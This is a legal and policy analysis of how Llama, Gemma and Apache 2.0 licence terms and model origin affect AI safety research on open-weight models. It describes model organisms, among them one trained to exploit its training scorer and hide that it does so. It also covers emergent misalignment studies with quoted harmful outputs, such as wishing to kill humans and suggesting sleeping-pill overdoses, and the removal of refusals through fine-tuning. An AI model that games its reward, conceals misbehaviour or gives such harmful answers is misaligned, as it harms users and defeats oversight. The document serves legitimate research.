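# Licence terms and model origin as limits on publishing AI safety research with open-weight models

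## Why do a model's licence and origin matter to a safety paper?

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. A model is open-weight if other people can download, run and modify its weights, whatever its licence says. The best-known families include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and the Chinese models Qwen, from Alibaba, and DeepSeek, from the company of the same name. Open weights provide less than open source does, because most developers who release weights keep back the training code and data, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

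AI safety researchers often publish on open-weight models, even when their real concern is the proprietary systems of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside parties can then restrict the work. The developer's licence may forbid some uses and set conditions on sharing a modified copy. Even where the licence allows everything, an employer or a government may object to the model's provenance, meaning who developed it, under which jurisdiction, and from what data and earlier models. Choosing a model with a permissive licence can make such objections more likely, because many of the models with the fewest licence conditions come from China.

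### Model organisms and open proxies

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller dataset. Researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of added parameters that is loaded together with those weights. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so anyone who wants to repeat such an experiment also needs the base model and the right to use it.

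Safety researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it, much as biologists study disease in mice. Such a model is called a model organism. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, argued for this method. People worried about AI systems that trick their own training process, but hardly anyone had strong empirical evidence of it, and model organisms would let researchers study it directly.

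Companies can make such specimens from their own models, but they rarely share them. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scorer that rates answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Outsiders could read about the exercise but could not repeat it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, therefore rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data so that other groups could test detection methods. Their Llama model is an open proxy, an open-weight model that stands in for a proprietary one in published research.

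Two questioning techniques that had drawn revealing answers from Anthropic's model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts failed almost completely on the Llama copy. This difference affects what experiments on a proxy can prove about the original. Sheshadri and colleagues had also simplified the training, which may explain the gap as much as the change of base model does.

Groups outside the companies have further reasons to work on open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, needs direct access to the parameters, and an online interface does not give it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and open weights let poorer institutions study a system they could not afford to build. The best open-weight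 proxies for proprietary models are only several months behind the frontier, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that open weights remove many of the obstacles that closed models pose to scientific inference, but that some questions also require the training data. Only a few model families, such as OLMo, release this data.

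### Copyright licence, contract and use policy

People speak loosely of "the licence" of a model, but three different instruments may be at work, and they bind in different ways.

A copyright licence is the owner's permission to copy, modify and redistribute a work, which copyright law would otherwise forbid. It takes effect without a signature. A person who breaks its conditions loses the permission and infringes the copyright, if one exists. It is doubtful that model weights are covered, because copyright protects human authorship and a training process sets the weights. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent on the point.

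Because a contract rests on agreement, it can bind a user even if the weights have no copyright, but it binds only those who accepted it. Clicking "I accept" before a download is good evidence of acceptance. Merely linking to the terms is much weaker evidence, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms presented this way. Someone who gets the model from a third party may never have agreed to anything. Drafters try to solve this with flow-down terms, which require anyone passing on the model to impose certain conditions on the next recipient.

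A use policy is a list of forbidden uses that gains legal force when a licence or contract incorporates it. Meta's Acceptable Use Policy is part of the Llama licence, and Google's Prohibited Use Policy was part of the older Gemma terms. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' licences and documentation pages do not refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and Chae and colleagues believe its grant of rights is too broad to allow restrictions on use.

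Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences. Both allow modification and redistribution with few conditions, chiefly that copies keep the legal notices, and neither lists forbidden uses. A restricted licence adds such a list or limits who may use the model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not consider restricted licences open source. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objects to Llama 2's terms because nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be good, and Meta's policy ruled out whole areas, such as critical infrastructure, where a model might do a lot of good. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the Llama terms as a "bespoke commercial license" that balances openness with protection against misuse.

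Google has moved Gemma from terms that restrict harmful uses to a standard open-source licence. When it launched Gemma, it deliberately avoided the term "open source", and *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explained that developers who used the models agreed to avoid harmful uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma generation under Apache 2.0, so that developers need not "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

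Chae and colleagues counted the licences of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4%. Custom licences with built-in use restrictions, such as Llama's, covered 17.8%, and Gemma models, which were all under the older Gemma terms at the time, made up another 3.4%. Qwen models alone made up 19.2% of the list, close to a third of the permissive group. Downloads are a poor guide to what safety researchers use, but they show what a researcher finds when looking for a model without conditions.

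### One study in five stages

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Truthful AI, posted a paper on what they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The study used both a proprietary model and an open one, so it is a useful example of where a licence or an objection to a model's origin can affect a safety paper.

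The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* names the two main models as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model specialised in programming. The researchers downloaded the Qwen model but never held GPT-4o's weights. For GPT-4o, they used a paid OpenAI service in which customers supply examples and the company does the training. OpenAI also ran automated safety tests on the resulting models and monitored their use, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

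A licence can restrict who may have a model's weights. Meta, for instance, withholds the rights to its image-reading Llama models from companies and individuals based in the European Union. Employers and governments can also ban a model from their computers for reasons unrelated to its licence. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, so it affects a scientist at a civilian agency but not one at a private company who wants the same weights for the same experiment.

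For the training, the team next adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for code with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. If a use policy restricts the work at all, it does so at this stage, because the researcher is now teaching a model to do something harmful. Whether the Llama and Gemma policies forbid that depends on their wording. Meta invites researchers to write in if their plans are prohibited or unclear, and decides case by case. But the emergent misalignment study shows how awkward it would be to ask permission in advance. Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "a totally accidental finding" (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The team could have described its plan to train on insecure code, but nobody expected this to produce a model that would talk of enslaving people. A funder or an ethics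 board may also object at this stage, but its objection would be to the harmful behaviour, whoever made the base model.

The GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of open-ended questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. When asked for a wish, the altered model wrote that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It also suggested large doses of sleeping pills to a bored user. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and the small GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question called for code.

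In control experiments, a model trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed well behaved. So did one trained on the same insecure answers when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the change, and Evans took the result to suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. The amount of data also mattered, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

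The 20% and 5.9% figures are for GPT-4o. Quanta Magazine reports that open models "similarly produced misaligned answers", and Giordani (2025) writes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and the Qwen coding model. The Qwen result mattered to the paper's argument because it showed that the effect was not limited to one company's product.

Testing also involves deliberately having the model write harmful text, which a use policy may cover even if only the researchers read it. A reviewer can also object to a model's origin on scientific grounds, asking whether we can learn much about an American assistant from a Chinese-developed coding model. Concerns about data collection and possible leaks, which led South Korea to restrict DeepSeek on government computers in 2025, are weaker for downloaded weights because a model running on a laboratory's own machines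 need not send anything to its developer.

Publishing the paper's text is the step a licence restricts least, because an article contains no weights and the attribution duties in the Llama terms apply to distributing models, or products and services built on them. Objections at this step are more likely to come from an institution that reviews papers before release and dislikes the subject or does not want to be associated with a Chinese model. Betley's team had a different concern before publishing: whether the result was surprising. They described possible findings to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be, and the respondents rated the actual findings highly surprising.

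Licence conditions add up at the last stage, the release of weights and data. A permissive licence requires little more than preserving existing notices. The Llama terms require the release to include a copy of the licence and follow rules on labelling and naming. An employer or government may also object to releasing a deliberately harmful model or a derivative of a Chinese one.

Follow-up work shows what release makes possible. Giordani, at Princeton, used the study's public data to compare three versions of the Qwen coding model: the raw model, the version Alibaba had trained to be a helpful assistant, and the version misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code. The raw and misaligned versions gave a harmful sentence from the original study similarly high probabilities, while the assistant version suppressed it. Giordani concluded that the fine-tuning had eroded earlier safety training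 rather than taught the model anything new, though he does not present this as definitive causal proof.

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give a rather different account in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components and found that one, which they call a "toxic persona", most strongly controlled the effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the altered versions less so. A GPT-4o without safety training also became about as misaligned as the normal one when trained on bad advice, which suggests that lost safety training is not the full explanation. Outsiders can redo Giordani's measurements, but nobody outside OpenAI can redo Wang and colleagues' measurements on GPT-4o, because they require the weights.

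Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat even the original GPT-4o experiment. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from everyone else on January 6, 2027. Eight days later, it will shut down GPT-4o and all its fine-tuned versions on its own platform. Microsoft, which also sells access to GPT-4o, plans to keep fine-tuned copies running until March 31, 2027. After that, outsiders will be able to repeat only the Qwen half of the study.

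## Do the Llama and Gemma terms allow a model to be trained to misbehave?

Betley's team fine-tuned an open model licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. Anyone repeating the experiment on a Llama model, or on a Gemma model older than Gemma 4, would first have to read that model's list of forbidden uses.

Both developers allow fine-tuning in general. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets the licensee modify the model, make derivative works and own the modifications. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) also permit modification. Neither document requires the modified model to be as safe as the original. The possible obstacle is the use policy, because Meta or Google may terminate the licence of a researcher who breaches it, and the researcher must then delete the weights. Google's terms also require the researcher to delete derivatives, which would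 include a model organism built on Gemma.

The terms are a more serious obstacle for some experiments than for others. Training a model on insecure code, or training it to deceive its examiners in a closed test, is fairly easy to defend under every version of the policies. Deliberately removing a model's refusals is much harder to defend under the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, and it is doubtful under the older Gemma terms.

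### Six versions of the Llama policy

Each version of Meta's policy begins with a promise not to use the model, or allow others to use it, for certain purposes. Four headings have stayed the same since Llama 2. They cover, in order, violations of the law or of other people's rights, activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, intentional deception of others, and failure to tell end users about the known dangers of an AI system.

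The items under these headings have changed. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* do not ban removing safety measures. The ban first appeared in the *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released in September 2024. Meta kept it in the Llama 3.3 policy, which is on the *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* download page, and in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

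| Policy | Ban on malicious code | Ban on removing safety measures | Ban on interacting with harmful third-party tools and models | Names US biological and chemical weapons laws | Excludes EU licensees from multimodal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
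| Llama 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under item 1.h of the Llama 4 policy, licensees may not intentionally "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", help anyone else to do so, or enable functions that Meta has disabled. Citations of the item should name the policy version, because a lettering error in the Llama 2 policy makes its item 1.h the ban on malicious code.

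Meta's FAQ explains what "disinformation" and "critical infrastructure" mean in the policy, but it has no entry for "safety measures". The phrase could refer to separate software that screens questions and answers, or to the model's own trained habit of refusing harmful requests. There is good reason to think it includes the trained refusals. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers say they train models on human feedback partly to reduce the chance of outputs that would violate their use policies. It also notes that the risks Meta wanted this training to reduce in Llama 2 correspond to the model's use policy. Besides, anyone who downloads a model can run it without a filter, which leaves the trained refusals as the only safety measure to remove.

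If that is right, the ban affects the assistant versions of Llama more than the raw versions. A raw model has learned to continue text and has had little or no training in refusal, so a researcher who teaches it to misbehave has hardly any safeguards to remove. Researchers can't use a raw version of Llama 3.3, because Meta released only the assistant version.

Llama 3.2 also added a fifth heading, which, read literally, covers some ordinary safety work. Licensees may not have the model interact with third-party tools, models or software designed to produce unlawful content or for "unlawful or harmful conduct". Suppose a group downloads a model organism that another laboratory trained to behave harmfully, and uses Llama 3.3 to question it and grade its answers. A Llama model is then interacting with a third-party model designed for harmful conduct. The experiment's legality is no defence,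 because the heading also covers "harmful" conduct. A better defence is that the other laboratory designed its model so that the harmful behaviour could be studied.

Of the six versions, Llama 3.1 restricts safety researchers the least. It predates the ban on removing safety measures, the fifth heading and the EU exclusion. Researchers may also train other models on its outputs with attribution to Llama, whereas Meta restricted this for Llama 2 and Llama 3. This helps anyone who fine-tunes one model on examples generated by another. But Meta apparently no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B in its own download flow, and its FAQ lists Llama 3.3 70B as the replacement, which is a better model with a stricter policy.

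### The Gemma ban

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (February 2024) predates Llama 3.2 by seven months. Its list of dangerous, illegal or malicious activities includes "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". The same item forbids users to "intentionally drive" Gemma or a derivative to act in a way that violates the policy.

"Safety filters" is narrower than Meta's "safety measures". A filter is usually a separate program, so someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing could argue that no filter was involved. The second half of the item still covers most such cases, because a researcher who wants to find out what a model will do without its refusals has to give it requests it used to refuse, and many of those will ask for something on Google's list.

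Unlike Meta's ban, the second half applies only if the resulting behaviour contravenes the policy, and some model organisms don't contravene it. For example, a Gemma model might deliberately do badly in arithmetic tests, or hide a preference for a particular word. Safety researchers could learn a good deal from either model, and Google's policy mentions neither behaviour.

Google's wording on harmful text is stricter than Meta's, though. Its policy forbids generating content that "may harm" individuals or groups, such as content that promotes hatred, violence or self-harm. Generating such text breaks the policy even if nobody outside the laboratory reads it. The item on misinformation uses the words "generate and distribute", so it doesn't cover false statements that stay on the researchers' own machines.

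### The narrow and the wide reading

Both bans appear in lists whose headings describe something worse than modifying a model. Meta's heading is "Violate the law or others' rights", and Google's refers to dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. Both policies join the heading to the list with the word "including", which can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, the heading defines what is prohibited and the items are examples. Meta then forbids a licensee to remove Llama's refusals in order to commit fraud or help someone else commit it. A scientist who removes them to measure a risk violates neither the law nor anyone's rights, so Meta does not forbid it.

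On the wide reading, the items define what the heading covers, and the heading itself adds little. Meta therefore forbids anyone from intentionally removing a safety measure, whatever the purpose.

Several things favour the narrow reading. Most of the neighbouring items in Meta's list describe conduct that is plainly unlawful or violates someone's rights, such as human trafficking, practising medicine without a licence or infringing a copyright. The licence grants a broad right to modify the model, which would mean much less if every change to its safety training were a breach. Meta also asks people to report risky content that the model generates, and looking for such content systematically is hard without trying to provoke it. California law governs both the Llama and the Gemma terms. Under the state's Civil Code, courts should resolve any remaining uncertainty against the party that caused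 it, which here would normally be the company that drafted the terms.

The main argument for the wide reading is that the narrow one would leave Meta's ban with almost no effect. Removing refusals from a model on one's own computer is not in itself a crime. If the ban covered only removals that were unlawful for some other reason, it would add nothing to the heading above it, and under the Civil Code courts must also give effect to every part of a contract where they reasonably can. The reference to functionality that Meta has disabled also supports the wide reading, since enabling a disabled feature is not a typical way to break the law. Finally, Meta presumably meant the ban to add something, because it put the ban in a policy that already forbade "any other criminal activity".

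This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Meta sometimes adds items that change nothing. In the same revision, it named two US laws against biological and chemical weapons, although the earlier policies already prohibited all criminal activity. The new ban may likewise restate an existing prohibition.

The argument from redundancy is weaker for Gemma. Plenty of lawful conduct is malicious or dangerous, so Google's ban still has an effect even on the narrow reading. For example, it would cover a person who overrides a filter to torment an acquaintance, whether or not the messages were illegal. The terms define "including" as "including without limitation", which confirms that the list is incomplete but does not settle whether each item must also fit the heading.

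Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which governs AI products that run on Google's own servers, contains a similar ban on circumventing safety filters, under a heading about compromising the security of Google's or other people's services. That concern may apply to someone who manipulates a hosted model, but not to a researcher working on a private copy of Gemma, who isn't using a service. The comparison gives some support to the narrow reading of the Gemma ban, although Google may have had different aims in the two policies.

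On the wording alone, the wide reading seems more likely for Meta's ban and the narrow reading for Google's, though the case for each is weak. A university lawyer approving a project will probably assume the wide reading of both, because an error in that direction is less risky.

### Training on insecure code

Suppose a team repeats Betley's emergent misalignment study on Llama 3.3. All six versions of Meta's policy forbid creating malicious code, or doing anything else that "could" impair the proper working or integrity of a computer system. Malicious code normally means code written to do harm. A security flaw like those in the study's examples harms nobody until one person installs the program and another exploits it.

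The narrow reading allows the experiment, because flawed code on a laboratory's disk breaks no law and violates nobody's rights. The wide reading might not allow it, because the terms use the word "could", and the code could impair a system if it left the laboratory.

But if the wide reading means that insecure code alone breaches the policy, then training Betley's well-behaved control model, which learned from the same insecure answers in a teaching context, would breach it as much as training the misaligned model. So would an ordinary software security course that used Llama to write flawed programs for students to repair. Meta probably did not intend this, and "malicious" describes neither use well.

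The ban on removing safety measures covers only intentional removal. If Giordani is right that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training, the experiment does remove a safety measure, but Betley's team did not expect that result. Anyone who repeats the study now does expect it, and usually hopes for it. So on the wide reading, the original experiment would have been allowed on Llama 3.3, but a replication might not be.

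With Gemma, problems are more likely to arise when the researchers test the finished model. If a Gemma derivative repeated the altered GPT-4o's advice about sleeping pills, it would have generated content that encourages self-harm, and the replicating team would have knowingly caused it to do so. Only the narrow reading gives that team a good defence, because a contained experiment is neither dangerous nor malicious. Meta's terms list self-harm under activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals, and an answer to an invented user endangers nobody.

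### Training a model to deceive in a test

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to conceal its misbehaviour. Whether this breaches Meta's third heading, which forbids licensees to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", depends on who counts as "others". The researchers know what they have trained, and a simulated user is not a person. Investigators in an auditing exercise do not know what the model is hiding, but they know that it is hiding something and have agreed to look for it.

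Meta seems to have written the items under the heading with the public in mind. They cover fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation without consent, fake reviews and passing off the model's text as human writing. None of them describes a model that lies to the people testing it, so this experiment is allowed on the narrow reading and probably on the wide one.

Studies with human participants need more care. Meta defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information, or information presented so as to suggest a false conclusion, that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". The words "or does" mean that intent is not required. If volunteers talk to a deceptive Llama model without knowing that its statements may be false, and some of them believe it, the experiment has produced disinformation by Meta's definition. Ethics boards usually require researchers to tell participants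 the truth afterwards, but the definition makes no exception for falsehoods that are later corrected. The researchers would have to rely on the heading and argue that an approved study with proper consent does not deceive people in the sense Meta meant.

Google's policy causes less difficulty here. It forbids generating and distributing content intended to mislead, and a closed test involves no distribution. It also forbids generating content for "deceptive or fraudulent activities", but lists this with spam, phishing and malware as an example of abusing or disrupting services.

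Even on a wide reading, the ban on removing safety measures cannot cover everything Meta trained into the assistant. Meta describes the tuning of Llama 3.3 as aligning the model with human preferences for both helpfulness and safety. If every result of that tuning counted as a safety measure, almost any fine-tuning that made the model less polite or more opinionated would be a breach, and little would remain of the right to modify it. So even if Meta trained the assistant to be honest and deceptive training removes that honesty, this alone is not enough to bring the experiment under the ban.

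### Removing refusals to measure risk

Some researchers fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then measure how useful its answers would be to a criminal who did the same. Developers and governments need these results because a downloadable model that behaves well at release may behave very differently after someone else trains it.

The policies for Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 do not forbid the removal itself, so the researcher has to consider only what the model then produces. On the wide reading, the policies for 3.2, 3.3 and 4 forbid the experiment outright, because the removal is intentional and a good purpose makes no difference. On the narrow reading, they allow it as long as nobody breaks the law or violates anyone's rights.

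The choice of test questions matters under every version. Meta forbids assisting in the planning or development of activities that present a risk of death or injury, and since Llama 3.2 this prohibition has named the laws on biological and chemical weapons. Scoring a model on biology exam questions is far from what Meta prohibits, but asking it for complete working instructions is much closer and could raise legal problems separate from Meta's terms.

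For Gemma, a researcher could argue that removing trained refusals does not breach the terms, because refusals are not "filters". On the wide reading, testing the model would still be a breach, since the test is meant to make the model do things on Google's list of prohibited uses. On the narrow reading, the researcher would have to show that the work was neither dangerous nor malicious. That would be easier to show if the weights and the model's answers stayed inside the laboratory than if they were published.

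Meta's ban may also affect tests of other companies' models. It refers to "usage restrictions or other safety measures" without limiting these to Llama's own. Researchers sometimes have one model write prompts designed to get past another's safeguards. If the ban is read broadly, a licensee is not allowed to use Llama 3.3 for this, even if the other company has asked for the test.

### No general exemption for research

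A clause that exempted good-faith research would remove most of these doubts. Neither the Llama policies nor the Gemma policy has one.

Google makes an exception for science only in its ban on sexually explicit material, which does not extend to content for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes. This is of little use to someone who studies deception or insecure code. It may even hurt their case, because it shows that Google thought of scientific purposes when it wrote the policy and mentioned them in only one place.

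Google's policy for its hosted AI products is more generous. Under it, Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms. The decision is Google's, but a scientist who experiments on a hosted model can at least ask for an exception. The terms for the older Gemma models mention no power to make exceptions and no procedure for requesting permission.

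According to its documentation, Meta intends Llama 3.3 for "commercial and research use", but anything the use policy prohibits is out of scope. A research purpose therefore does not make a prohibited use acceptable.

Meta instead offers permission case by case. In its FAQ, it invites requests from researchers, academic institutions, government agencies and their partners, among others. Requests can cover uses that need clarification and uses that the licence or the policy "currently" prohibits, so a successful applicant could get permission for a prohibited use. Applicants must send a detailed request. The FAQ gives no deadline for an answer and no criteria for the decision.

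Meta's invitation to ask for permission also somewhat supports the wide reading, since researchers would have no need to ask if a research purpose were enough to take a project outside the bans. The support is limited because the same invitation covers military work and the operation of critical infrastructure, where a government agency might want permission for reasons unrelated to safety research.

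Asking Meta whether its terms allow a project makes most sense when the project removes refusals. Betley's team could not have described its result in advance, but a team that plans to strip the refusals from Llama 3.3 knows what it wants to do and which item in the terms might forbid it. A written answer from Meta would settle the question for that project. However, a team that asks and is told no, or gets no reply, is in a more awkward position than one that relied on a reasonable reading of the text.

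### The exclusion of EU licensees

The policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 end with a restriction on multimodal models, which accept images or other media as well as text. Meta does not grant the licence rights for these models to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there, whatever they plan to do with the models. People who only use a finished product that contains such a model are exempt.

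The Llama 3.2 licence grants a "worldwide" right to use and modify the model, and the exception for Europe appears only at the end of the use policy, where it is easy to miss. An American researcher who breaks a rule in the policy may lose their licence, but a researcher in Lyon never has a licence for the multimodal models, however harmless the experiment.

According to Meta's explanation of the exclusion, someone who lives in the EU but works directly for a company based elsewhere may use the multimodal models for that job, because the licence belongs to the employer, but not for a private project. A company based outside the EU may also have developers in its European office work with the models, and may sell products that contain them in Europe, but its EU-based affiliates may not take part in development or distribution. Two researchers in the same city can therefore have different rights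 to the same model, depending on where their employers are headquartered.

The position of European universities is less clear. The exclusion refers to individuals and companies, and a public university is not obviously a company. A university could arguably take the licence in its own name and let its staff use the model at work. But all of Meta's explanations concern companies, so relying on this argument would be a risk, which the university could avoid by choosing a text-only model.

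The EU restriction does not apply to text-only models. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn asked whether it applied to Llama 3.3 70B, since that model's policy includes it. A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the model handles only text and that the restriction covers only multimodal models. A European group can therefore repeat Sheshadri and colleagues' work on the same base model. It cannot do the same with Llama 4, because both models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, accept images.

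### Apache 2.0 for newer models

Both companies have since released models without a list of forbidden uses. Google did so first, with Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026. The family ranges from models small enough for phones and similar devices to one with 31 billion parameters. Google presented the change as giving more autonomy to researchers, who may now modify the models "however they see fit". The licence permits all three experiments. Researchers are still bound by the law and their institutions' rules, but they don't have to decide whether a trained refusal is a "safety filter".

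Meta followed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed its "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Apache 2.0 does not exclude Europeans, so researchers in the EU may use the model, including its image input, on the same terms as anyone else.

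Muse Glimmer is also a suitable subject for this kind of research. Meta trained it on examples of safe behaviour and then penalised violations of its safety policy in further training, so the model has safeguards for researchers to study, weaken or remove. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), researchers can train an adapter for it on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Many university groups can get one.

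Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* refers developers to a usage policy but has only the word "link" in square brackets where the address should be. This looks like an oversight. The page releases every file under Apache 2.0 and lists as out of scope only uses that break the law or the Apache terms. A passing reference to a missing document can hardly add conditions to a standard licence, although a cautious institution might want Meta to confirm this.

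Meta still uses custom licences for some models. In October 2026 it released a model with 816 billion parameters, far larger than Muse Glimmer. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model's new Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use it for free. The announcement does not specify whether any uses are forbidden, so researchers would need to read the licence itself to find out whether it gives them the same freedoms as Muse Glimmer's.

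Neither company released its older models from their terms. Google revised the Gemma terms on April 1, 2026, the day before Gemma 4 came out, and added a note directing Gemma 4 users to a separate licence. The clauses match those in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025), including the one that incorporates the use policy. They still govern the earlier generations, so the ban on overriding safety filters applies to a team that repeats an experiment on Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, but not to one that moves to Gemma 4.

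The Llama models likewise remain under the licences and policies that Meta issued with them. The policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 ban removing safety measures, which the older policies for Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 do not. Sheshadri and colleagues' model organism is derived from Llama 3.3, so anyone building on it in 2026 must still accept the stricter policy.

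## What must accompany released weights, adapters and training data?

A group that trains a model organism and keeps it in the laboratory must obey the use policy but does not have to attach labels or pass on documents. Those duties begin when somebody outside the group gets a copy, even if nothing has been published. Google counts any "transmission, publication, or other sharing" with a third party as distribution, and Meta's conditions apply to anyone who distributes a model or makes it available. Sending the weights to a co-author at another university or to a peer reviewer probably triggers the duties. Under Google's terms, letting outsiders query the model through a website probably does too, even though the weights stay in the laboratory.

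### Passing on a Llama model

Clause 1.b of Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) sets out the release conditions, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeats the clause with the version number changed. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must supply a copy of the agreement. According to the examples in Meta's FAQ, a link to it is also acceptable.

The group must "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama" on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or piece of documentation. According to Meta's FAQ, the words are prominent enough in the title, subtitle or first few sentences of a post, but not if they appear only in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article. Putting them in the opening lines of the model's download page should satisfy Meta.

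The model's name must begin with "Llama" if the group trained it using Llama or text that Llama generated. Meta licenses its trademark for this purpose only. Copies of Meta's own files must also include a text file called "Notice" with a one-line copyright statement.

All of this plainly applies to complete weights, but it is less clear what applies to an adapter. The duties to supply the agreement and display the phrase cover Meta's materials, "derivative works" of them, and products that contain either. The licence doesn't define "derivative works", a term from copyright law. An adapter is calculated from Llama's weights and is useless without them, but it includes none of them. A group could therefore argue that it isn't a derivative work, particularly if copyright doesn't protect weights. Meta would probably disagree, since its FAQ applies the duties to anything "built on" Llama. The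 naming rule doesn't depend on whether an adapter is a derivative work, because it covers any AI model fine-tuned using Llama. The only doubt is whether an adapter alone counts as an AI model.

Compliance takes a few lines of text, so there is little reason to dispute whether the licence covers an adapter. If the group also uploads Llama's tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, it is distributing something Meta made. It must then give recipients the agreement and the Notice file, whatever the status of the adapter.

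Llama's use policy makes licensees promise not to "allow others" to misuse the model. This probably means that a licensee must not authorise a forbidden use or knowingly help with one. Read literally, the promise might rule out any public release, because strangers can do what they like with downloaded weights, but Meta can't have meant that, since the licence expressly permits redistribution. A model organism is still a more awkward case than an ordinary fine-tuned model, because the research group has deliberately trained it to misbehave. Stating on the download page that the model is for research, and linking to the use policy, would help to show that the group did not authorise other uses.

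Meta relies on the opening of the licence, under which anyone who uses or distributes any part of the Llama materials accepts the terms. This is a weak flow-down term, because the group only has to give recipients a document and does not have to make them agree to anything.

### Training other models on Llama's answers

Clause 1.b.v of the Llama 3 licence barred licensees from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 3 and its derivatives. Meta deleted the clause in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1, as the line-by-line comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows.

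Teaching another company's model to lie probably still counted as "improving" it. The same licence refers to using Llama to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model, which treats training as a kind of improvement. Meta's FAQ also describes the old restriction as a ban on using outputs to train another model, and does not mention whether that model gets better.

Under the Llama 3.1 and later licences, the researcher may train a Qwen model on Llama's outputs and publish it if its name begins with "Llama". The model doesn't need to display "Built with Llama" because, as Meta explains, a model trained only on outputs may contain no part of Llama. This is consistent with another edit from July 2024, which changed the display rule to cover products that "contain" Llama instead of products that "use" it.

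The old ban still applies to anyone who generates training data with Llama 2 or Llama 3. The ban is easy to overlook because the examples look the same whichever version generated them.

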